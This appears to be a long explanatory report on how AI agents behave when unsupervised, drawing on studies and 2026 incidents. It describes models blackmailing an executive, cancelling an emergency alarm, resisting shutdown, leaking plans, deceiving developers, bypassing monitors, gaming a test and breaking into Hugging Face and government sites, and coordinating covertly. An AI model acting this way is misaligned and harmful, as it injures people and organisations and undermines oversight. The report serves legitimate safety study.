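In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models of the time as agents without giving them a task. Each agent could write to a memory and message a human operator, but it could not run code or act on the outside world. The prompt told the agent that it could do what it wanted. Each time the agent finished a response, the program restarted it with its own notes, for ten cycles. Szeider ran each model three times.

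None of the 18 agents idled. Seven of them, including all those running on OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, set themselves projects. One o3 agent started with ant colonies and invented a search method in which the ants also leave a repellent scent. It then wrote a program to test the method and found four bugs by tracing through the code. Four agents experimented on themselves. One of these, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrongly predicted the first thing it would do in its next cycle. The remaining seven agents, including all three that ran on Claude Opus 4.1, wrote philosophy about their own nature.

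Szeider reports that no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session. That is some evidence against the idea that today's models start gathering resources as soon as nobody directs them. But 18 runs are too few to exclude something that happens only occasionally. If agents tried to escape in 6% of such runs, a study of this size would still see no attempt about a third of the time:

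(1 − 0.06)¹⁸ ≈ 0.33

The agents also had few means of escaping. The prompt described each one as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it existed in cycles, which discourages idling and encourages philosophical reflection. The study therefore shows what models do when they are asked to fill their time. An escaped agent might have no such prompt, or it might still be working on its old task.

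When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other with no set subject, they tend to end up thanking each other. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends towards from many starting points. *Primers • Claude 4*, a summary of the model's system card, says the state appeared in 90–100% of open-ended conversations between copies, and describes abstract spiritual language and messages made of emojis. In *Claude Finds God*, the interviewer of Bowman and Fish compares it to Buddhism or Eastern mysticism.

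This is about as harmless as an AI's behaviour can be, but the copies had nothing else to do. Agents with a difficult job may have other reasons to contact each other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes very hard hacking exercises in which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, worked alone. In 43% of sampled runs, its written reasoning included speculation about whether other agents were around and whether it could contact them. The figure for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was under 4%.

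### Help that goes further than anyone asked

Many people might welcome some unauthorised help from an AI agent, such as telling a regulator about evidence of fraud it found in its employer's files. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might lock users out of systems or email the press and the police if it saw apparent serious wrongdoing and its prompt told it to take initiative. The company warned that the model could act wrongly if its information was incomplete or misleading.

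Whether such reports do good depends heavily on how often an agent mistakes innocent files for evidence of wrongdoing. Suppose that agents review the files of 100,000 companies, of which 100 are committing fraud, and that they report 90% of the guilty companies but also 1% of the innocent ones. They would make 90 correct accusations and 999 false ones, so only about one report in twelve would be right. Experiments therefore need to include innocent companies, because a test made up only of frauds can't show whether a model that reports them all is good at detecting fraud or just quick to accuse.

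*Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025, included a related case in which nobody had done anything wrong. According to Salib's *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025), the researchers told 16 models that they were email agents at a fictional company. In one scenario, the agent had a goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, that conflicted with the company's new direction. An apparent competitor asked for confidential plans. The researchers made clear that the agent would not be replaced for refusing and would not improve its position by leaking the plans.

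All 16 models leaked the plans at least some of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 4% of runs and GPT-4o in 6%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models did so in 99% or 100%. An agent acting for what it took to be the national interest could therefore seriously harm its employer, even when nothing threatened it. The rates varied too much, even between models from the same company, to predict this behaviour for AI agents in general.

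Most unrequested help is less dramatic. OpenAI had Sol and Astra each produce a new final turn for 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's coding work. An automated monitor checked these turns for serious misconduct, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's. At Astra's rate of 0.063%, a million tasks would produce about 630 flags.

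In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. The model extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, a user wanted emergency changes to go live from an unreviewed branch of the code, and Astra altered the safeguard blocking them. Such actions may give the user a working system but also create a security hole. OpenAI attributes most such behaviour to overeagerness and to treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

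Apollo Research tested both models for OpenAI in a simulated study of AI welfare. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at its earlier rate. Astra may have falsified labels to protect the AI systems under study, then stopped once it had reason to think this would backfire. Or the explanation may have made accuracy seem more important. If the first interpretation is right, better information prevented the harm without changing the model's aim.

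### Blackmail and a cancelled alarm

The best-known experiment on hostile behaviour comes from the same Anthropic study. The agent learns from the company's email that an executive named Kyle plans to shut it down and replace it, and that Kyle is having an affair. In some versions, other messages show that colleagues have tried to change his mind and failed. Salib reports that five models from five companies blackmailed Kyle in 79% to 96% of runs, with Claude Opus 4 at 96%.

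In a harsher version, Kyle is in a server room that is running out of oxygen. An automatic call for help passes through the agent, which can cancel it. The models cancelled it about 60% of the time on average. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the only model that never did.

The threat of replacement changed the models' behaviour. In comparison runs without it, they did not blackmail anyone, and the only lapse was a single leak by Llama 4 Maverick in a hundred samples. The experiment also did not tell models to pursue a goal at all costs, an instruction that had made the results of earlier experiments easy to dismiss. Salib says the rates were still high in versions that gave the agent no goal and presented its replacement as a better system with the same aims.

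Critics can fairly object that the experimenters closed off the alternatives by including emails about failed attempts at persuasion. Salib accepts that many models would otherwise have tried persuasion first, and he does not expect 96% of real email agents to blackmail their managers. He replies that agents will often face replacement, and that some will conclude that asking nicely won't work. Companies do replace models regularly, but an agent will much more rarely have evidence in its inbox that the person responsible is having an affair.

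Another possibility is that the model was role-playing. An affair and a deadline in the same inbox resemble the opening of a thriller, and a model trained on human writing has read many thrillers, so it may have continued the story in the obvious direction. If so, the experiment is a poor guide to behaviour in an ordinary office, where nothing suggests a plot. If the emails were real, though, this explanation would make little difference to Kyle. Some models' written reasoning mentions a threat to their existence, which fits either explanation. Salib himself cautions that such reasoning may not reflect what produced the action.

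### Agents that keep working after a shutdown notice

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether AI models would resist shutdown in a scenario with no victim or secret (summarised in Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). Thirteen models had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a notice that running the command again would trigger a script to shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still went on to answer later problems.

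The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. But nobody had told them to allow the shutdown, and they did have instructions to finish the task. When the experimenters added instructions, resistance fell sharply:

| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown requests | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if this interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
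| Put shutdown above every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models that the way to shut themselves down was to ask for the next task as usual, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers gave a reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

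One would expect the opposite from an agent determined to survive. In Anthropic's experiment, models responded to news of their replacement with blackmail, while here they complied. The situations differed in other ways, since the models in the shutdown test had clear instructions to comply and nobody to blackmail. Still, the two results together fit a general drive for self-preservation less well than a tendency to finish the assigned job unless somebody clearly says to stop. That tendency could be nearly as troublesome in a program that nobody can reach with new instructions.

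Thorstad argues that the experiment is weak evidence about catastrophe because it was one study of one task, with nothing important at stake. He also attributes the problem largely to Grok 4, one of thirteen models. That is fair if the question is whether models disobey a clear order. But two other models also kept working after a shutdown notice until somebody told them to obey it, and an operator in a hurry might forget to include that instruction. The alarm scenario partly answers his point about stakes, since a fictional life was at risk, but it was far more contrived.

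### What newer models do

The models in the 2025 experiments are now out of date. OpenAI's tests of Sol and Astra cover similar temptations but do not repeat the blackmail and shutdown scenarios, so the 96% from 2025 and the figures below do not form a trend. The last row comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, and the others come from OpenAI.

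| Behaviour, as a share of runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a planted target outside the assigned hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Looks for a way round a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Retries or bypasses an action that a safety monitor has refused | 5% | 0% |
| Follows improper instructions left on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in office work, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
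| Does so despite rules on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Completes an unrequested attack on simulated outside software | 6.3% | 29.2% |

For the test in the first row, OpenAI chose the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises and put a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the agent had no legitimate reason to attack. Reaching that copy was much easier than solving the problem. Astra never tried to, even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs. OpenAI developed this test after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It says it didn't build training exercises to match the test, though its training did penalise cheating elsewhere.

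AISI's simulation produced the opposite trend. AISI gave the models a difficult security exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be open by accident. Other language models simulated the outside world, so the models being tested could not reach any real system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people's programs rely on.

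Astra invented identities to deceive the simulated developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. Sometimes it made useful contributions first to build trust. It did all this for the assigned exercise, and injuring the developers was never the goal. But the deception was a hostile means, not just a by-product, because the plan could work only if the developers were fooled.

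As in the shutdown tests, the wording of the instructions made a great difference. OpenAI, which published some of AISI's results three weeks earlier, reports that Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. This thirtyfold drop suggests that careful instructions prevent most attacks, though a company running 10,000 such agents at the lower rate would still expect 40. The 12% is well below the later 29.2%, but the two figures may come from different versions of the test, so the gap is not evidence that the model changed.

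In a set of runs chosen because they were especially likely to go wrong, Astra considered the scope of the exercise in its reasoning every time, so it was not simply unaware of the limits. It often asked the user for permission and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human contractor might read such a reply the same way, but Astra sometimes did so even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission, yet they attacked less often, so asking does little for safety unless somebody is there to refuse.

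Astra left one forbidden target alone in every run but attacked another in more than a quarter of runs. Training may have taught it to avoid some kinds of trespass but not others. It may also have attacked because it thought the simulated internet was fake. AISI found that Astra often considered this possibility and sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. The results are a warning about how Astra might act on real networks if the first explanation is right, but much weaker evidence if it attacked because it thought the network was fake. In a separate test, AISI saw no unprompted sabotage when Astra helped with AI safety research.

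The danger a model poses depends on its ability as well as its willingness to attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes another AISI exercise, in which researchers told models to break into a well-defended network of running computers. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while Sol failed every time. The newer version typically needed about 15 hours and $168. The researchers had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were on duty, and a configuration error made the start easier than intended. Because the break-in was the assigned task, the exercise doesn't show what these models do unasked. But it does mean that a model could do more damage than its predecessor when it oversteps, even if it oversteps less often.

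### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness can distort these rates in either direction. A model may behave better than usual if it thinks people are watching, or worse if it thinks the victims are fictional. In Anthropic's 2025 study, models told to consider whether they were in an evaluation blackmailed and leaked less in the runs where they suspected they were. Salib concludes that models would, if anything, behave worse in real deployments.

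That inference is reasonable but uncertain, because the runs were in effect grouped by what the models said, and runs in which a model calls the scenario real may differ in other ways from runs in which it doesn't. AISI worries that the second pattern applies to Astra. So there is no standard way to convert a laboratory rate into a real-world one.

Models' awareness of being tested is a growing problem. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort. At the highest level, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo had three days for its tests, and it concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. The same caution applies to bad results.

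OpenAI partly addresses the problem of models recognizing tests by replaying past coding tasks, which are ordinary work rather than dramatic scenarios involving affairs or dying executives. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

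This is better evidence about everyday behaviour than the contrived dilemmas, but it has two gaps. The first is that each replay covers only the last turn of one task, so it can't show what an agent does when left alone for several days. The second is that OpenAI checks whether a model has noticed a test by reading its reasoning, but a model may notice without writing about it, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misconduct than that of earlier models.

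Making the tests harder to recognise may not be enough. In April 2026, AISI reported that, despite its precautions, an agent it had placed in a sealed environment had identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of its research history.

The experimenters' stronger reply is that even if every attack in the September simulation followed from a correct guess that the internet was fake, the same model might one day guess wrongly and do real harm. According to OpenAI, in earlier security incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before attacking targets outside their assignment. In AISI's own exercise of 122 runs, some agents acted against real people and organisations.

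AISI based that simulation on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. It argues that past incidents are a good source of tests for related failures, and that its method could be expanded a great deal. But according to Help Net Security, the institute also says that finding kinds of failure no earlier model has shown is still an urgent, unsolved problem.

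## What agents did when they got loose in 2026

During 2026, AI agents got into the computers of real companies and public services without being told to. Most of these agents were in tests or training runs at the time. The incidents are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave, because nobody set them up to measure that. But they do show what some agents did when they could reach real systems, and in a few cases investigators could read the agents' reasoning.

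### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test OpenAI was using to measure hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. Each was supposed to work alone and offline, but on 8 July some agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

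*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

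Together with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), their account gives this sequence:

- On 9 July, an agent looking for answers took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. It found nothing useful, but the agents kept the application as a base.
- On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials lying exposed on the internet and shared them.
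- On 11 July, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.
- On 13 July, Hugging Face cut off their access.
- On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. A security alert went off, and OpenAI began stopping the tests.

The agents were therefore active on other companies' systems for about four days, and OpenAI began stopping them eleven days after they first got online. It could have acted much earlier, because an OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know what that meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signs.

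When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it could say that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used or who was running it. OpenAI did not make the connection until 20 July.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took complete control of one. They obtained credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's internal messaging. According to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appear to concern hacking tests. Some of the Sol agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and investigate more than 17,000 recorded actions.

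The agents also had smaller targets. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI said its agents had used four accounts on four other services. Parse, a startup that searched public web links for traces of the agents, found that they had tried to search and download Hugging Face's private staff messages. DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* adds that it is unclear whether they succeeded.

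None of the known damage comes close to $1.4 billion, the upper limit of Stix and colleagues' "Deviation" category. Luck may be part of the reason. Many of the agents' runs ended at the start of 12 July, including those of every coordinator the investigators had identified, and activity against Hugging Face dropped. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the runs ended then.

### What the agents were trying to do

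The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read that ExploitGym also checks whether an agent got its flag through the intended weakness, and many of them had tasks where that was impossible. They broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about this second check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, so the flags they already had would have passed, and the attack did not improve their scores.

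Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' past attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or past attempts for about 30. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for answers to copy. The difference matters to anyone designing tests, but neither motive involved Hugging Face's staff or users.

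Investigators later found that agents often noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their assignment, and they found none that had concluded the attack was part of the test. These findings contradict Forlini, who had written in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because it had no permission to harm real systems. When a different agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, the agent that had stopped treated this as authorisation.

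A few agents refused to take part, and OpenAI says some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

Those that did attack showed some restraint. One asked the others for permission to email a dataset's owner, and another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that his main lesson from the incident was that the agents weren't trying to break things. He pointed out that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it asked the service only to simulate the result. This is good evidence that the agents didn't want to destroy anything, but weaker evidence that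 they cared about Hugging Face, because simulating a command is also a convenient way to learn what a stolen credential allows.

In the same sample of 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in acquiring credentials or shared computing infrastructure, often without a clear idea of how these would help. This is roughly what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted about resources. Self-preservation was much less evident. Some agents deliberately risked their runs, and so their chance of passing, on experiments that could only help others. Agents whose runs were about to end also passed on what they had learned. Giving agents assignments that end is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a project can continue after every agent working on it has stopped.

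The test conditions explain much of the agents' behavior. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before July, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also left out safeguards that its public products have. It later tested how readily a model would break into infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that adding the ordinary ChatGPT instructions and software reduced this tendency more than a hundredfold. A model that is dangerous in one setting can apparently be fairly safe in another.

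The evidence that these agents meant no injury is fairly strong but has limits, and there is little evidence about where they would have stopped. Because the records were so long, Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although Sol agents had taken part in the attack. They warn that Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. They also had no mandate to ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants such investigations to answer that question, among others, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

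"By-product harm" is still the best description of what happened to Hugging Face, but it doesn't fit all of the harm equally well. The agents gained nothing from the company's repair costs, but they did need to get in and read private data, and some gave their uploads misleading descriptions to avoid suspicion. Like a student who breaks into a school office to see how an exam will be marked, they may have wished their target no harm, but they broke in deliberately. If loss of privacy is itself a harm, that harm was a means to the agents' end and therefore hostile.

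### Other break-ins during tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* adds that four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so there were three victims in total.

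The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, each playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which hackers look for hidden data in a practice system. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, that left the practice environment connected to the internet. Although the agents broke into real companies' systems, their conduct is easier to excuse than that of the agents in the Hugging Face case, because they had been told to attack something and the exercise was not properly separated from the real world.

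AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs of its own exercise. In one action, an agent pressured a maintainer of a real piece of software. This is more worrying than entering a server, even if it causes less damage, because the plan depends on changing what a particular person does. It is the clearest case of an agent working against somebody among the tests that went wrong.

Google and Meta have acknowledged similar incidents, according to DT Next, which reports that these were much smaller than what is already public about OpenAI's agents. The table below omits them because "similar" doesn't establish what those agents were trying to do or what they damaged.

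These cases are less independent than they look, because Irregular provided the test environment in all three of Anthropic's incidents. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has also mentioned incidents involving Irregular and AISI, which it says were separate from the attack on Hugging Face. One supplier's mistake can cause several incidents, and fixing it might prevent several more. But a shared supplier doesn't explain why the models attacked real systems once they could reach them. OpenAI's agents attacked real systems in July even though nobody had left a connection open by mistake.

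### Research tasks that went too far

An agent that has to pass a hacking test has an obvious reason to hack. OpenAI's agents also overstepped during ordinary research, which is closer to the work people give agents every day.

In June, one of them was looking for public figures on how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. When the normal route failed, it found a weakness in the website that publishes Medicare statistics and opened internal files. It saw no individual patient records, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*. OpenAI notified the agency on 10 September. TechRadar reports in one place that OpenAI discovered the incident in July and in another that it did so in mid-August, so the delay was at least three and a half weeks.

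OpenAI has since listed other Australian cases. Agents found an exposed access key for a health reporting system in Victoria and used it to retrieve settings and survey totals. Another agent, researching wildfires, extracted technical details that a parks service had not meant to publish. Huo (2026) reported for NPR, in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, that agents had copied public data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it on another website, and had used credentials they found online to take data from the Census Bureau. The research organisation Transluce said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website.

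Huo considers these cases less serious than the July attack, because the agents had permission to use the internet and, so far as anyone knew, had not obtained anything restricted from the American sites. That ranking is fair as a measure of damage, but the Medicare case may be more important as evidence of how agents behave. Nobody had told that agent to attack anything, and it was looking for a statistic about skin creams. The case fits MIRI's argument about obstacles in long tasks.

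It is harder to say whether agents tried to hide what they did. The security firm Asymmetric Security traced OpenAI's agents to 55 websites, including those of the Mayo Clinic and the International Energy Agency. It found that they had used temporary mailboxes and private accounts, and that some records of their activity had disappeared or become inaccessible. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* presents this as concealment in its headline, but the firm said only that the agents might have been covering their tracks. It could not rule out that restrictions in a test had led them to work this way. An agent that can't register with a normal mailbox will use a temporary one even if it has nothing to hide.

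An agent can also cause harm by giving advice. In March, a Meta engineer used an in-house agent to explain a technical question that a colleague had asked on an internal forum. The agent posted on the forum, and sensitive user data ended up exposed to unauthorized people. Landymore, writing for Futurism, blames a mix of AI hallucination (a confident false statement) and a game of telephone. As far as anyone can tell, the agent was trying to help. It did not break into any system, and the harm occurred after people acted on its mistake.

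### Talk, and a script that never ran

Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, opened in January 2026, and the agents there mostly talked. Some of the posters were human, so a post about machines plotting against their owners might have been written by a person for fun. The actual agents were there because people had set them up to post. Moltbook is decent evidence that many agents with not much to do will produce a lot of text and little else, as Szeider's experiment also suggested.

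But agents that share a problem can go from talking to acting. The message board behind the Hugging Face attack began just as innocently, with little in the first few messages to suggest an attack. Its earliest known predecessor was a note from 12 May in which an agent asked whether others had a missing file, and the July board started with a request for help. The agents that met there had powerful tools and the same kind of unsolvable task.

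On 17 October, an OpenAI research model in a training run was supposed to write a document about health and fitness priorities. Partway through, the system replaced the earlier conversation with a summary to save space. According to *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026), the summary was accurate, but the agent started looking for a program about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. When it couldn't find one, it assumed that a colleague had reset the system, and it wrote its own scripts, which would have secretly sent a copy of outgoing email to an unauthorised address.

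In its reasoning, the agent called the recipient an "attacker". Schock (2026), in *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie*, finds it especially significant that the agent carried on after seeing its real task again. The agent never ran the scripts, and no email went out. OpenAI's automatic monitoring detected the behaviour, and the company published the case on 18 November.

No one has identified a purpose for the scripts, although they look like an agent's preparations to betray its user. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, made sense given what the agents believed. The model may have slipped into a pattern from its training data, where stories and exercises about stolen email are common. That would be less sinister but not very comforting, since the scripts would copy email equally well whatever the reason for writing them.

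### Where the cases fall

The table sorts the incidents into the same grid of aims and effects as the invented examples at the start. Several placements are debatable, and "harm" covers anything from a nuisance to a serious breach.

| Aim | No significant effect | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None towards people** | Most of Moltbook; the copied SEC data; the data taken from the Census Bureau; the failed attempt on the Department of Education | – | Hugging Face and the Modal customer; OpenAI's own research computers; Anthropic's three organisations; Medicare and the other Australian services; most of AISI's unsanctioned actions |
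| **Benign** | – | Agents that tried to stop others from transferring Hugging Face's private data, if they succeeded | Meta's in-house agent |
| **Adverse** | The email-copying scripts, if the agent's own description is a guide to its aim | – | AISI's agent that put pressure on a software maintainer |

Most of the harm is in the top row. No agent in the table is known to have sought injury for its own sake. The two entries in the bottom row are there because one agent pressured a person and another used strange wording. The lack of known malice is reassuring, but the table also suggests that an AI can do harm without it.

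The break-ins had some useful consequences. JFrog, a software company, repaired a flaw that the agents had exploited, and Hugging Face closed the weaknesses they had used. Criminals might otherwise have found these first. But the flaws were fixed because people investigated and told the owners, as the agents had not reported them.

### Whether "rogue" is the right word

PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) calls OpenAI's models "rogue", as do many other reports. OpenAI prefers "misaligned". The case for "rogue" is that the agents in July recognised a limit and went past it, which is more than a malfunction. But the word suggests an AI with its own agenda, and these agents were still pursuing a score, as OpenAI had told them to. The word fits Anthropic's models even less well, since somebody had set them to attack and had left the connection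 open.

The choice of word also affects who gets the blame. Saying that an agent "went rogue" can make its developer look like another victim. Schneier instead asks why the authorities haven't charged OpenAI under American computer crime law, given that the Morris worm was also an experiment that escaped. Morris, however, intended his program to enter other people's computers, and the appeals court required prosecutors to prove that intent. OpenAI intended its agents to stay inside the test. Whether it took enough care to keep them there is a separate question, and the ignored warnings from May count against it.

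"Uncontrolled" is the more useful description because it leaves the motive open, although it fits the July agents imperfectly. They acted without anyone's direction, but OpenAI could still end their runs once it realised what was happening. They therefore did not meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, which requires that agents have become impossible to stop.

### The runs that nobody reports

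A list of incidents can't give the share of loose agents that do harm. That would require the number that got loose and did nothing, and nobody has published it. Anthropic's review comes closest to supplying a denominator:

6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 0.004%, or about one run in 23,500

But this includes every run in which Claude could have got online. In many of those runs, the model probably never noticed the connection, so its good behaviour shows little about what it would have done with it. AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122 is about 8%, nearly two thousand times as high. The two organisations used different tests and counted different things, since an unsanctioned action can be much less serious than a break-in. Neither percentage would be a sensible estimate for an escaped agent.

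The share of agents that joined the July attack depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers made up at most 3.5% of them. Among agents already on the message board when the attack began, the share was over 90%. The first figure is low mostly because few agents found the board, while the second comes from a group that had already found an unauthorised way to communicate and had mostly been looking for ways to cheat.

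Harmless and helpful escapes would seldom appear in any of these counts. An idle agent triggers no alarm, and a website's owner may never learn that an agent repaired the site unasked. OpenAI also told the New York Times that it was reviewing the most serious incidents before the milder ones, and Huo points out that the company has promised to publish only examples of major misbehaviour. The list of incidents is therefore skewed towards harm, like the published scenarios.

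The record of harmful incidents is incomplete too. OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations and expects the remaining work to take months. Some victims may prefer not to go public. Australia's Medicare agency learned of a June intrusion only because OpenAI looked for one. A developer that keeps poorer records, or doesn't look, would have nothing to disclose.

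## What experts estimate

The incidents of 2026 can't show how often an escape ends badly. Experts have offered estimates in surveys and public statements, but most of these are about how likely AI is to cause a disaster, not what an AI would do once it was loose.

### Surveys that ask about good outcomes too

The longest-running survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, all with people who had published at leading AI venues. In 2023 the project asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide their probability among five long-run effects on humanity. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the results for 2,704 responses:

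| Long-run effect on humanity | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| More good than bad | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| More bad than good | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 9% | 5% |

On average, respondents gave good outcomes a 52% chance and bad ones 27%. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, quotes the finding that 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad, and that 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, meaning something like extinction. About a third of all respondents (0.683 × 0.48) therefore held both views.

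Earlier surveys asked similar questions. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts, who put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at about one in three (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). That is close to the 27% from 2023, although the groups were different. In a 2019 survey of 296 machine-learning researchers, the median estimate for an extremely bad result was 2% (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022).

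AI Impacts conducted its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the project invited 19,874 researchers and about 10% replied, leaving 1,580 after it removed people invited by mistake. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

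The median had doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, while the mean had risen less, from 16.2%. The doubling exaggerates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median would have been lower if a few more had said 5%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study led by MIT, asked 272 experts to assess 24 specific risks, including AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. For each risk, the participants assigned probabilities to five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe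 by 2030.

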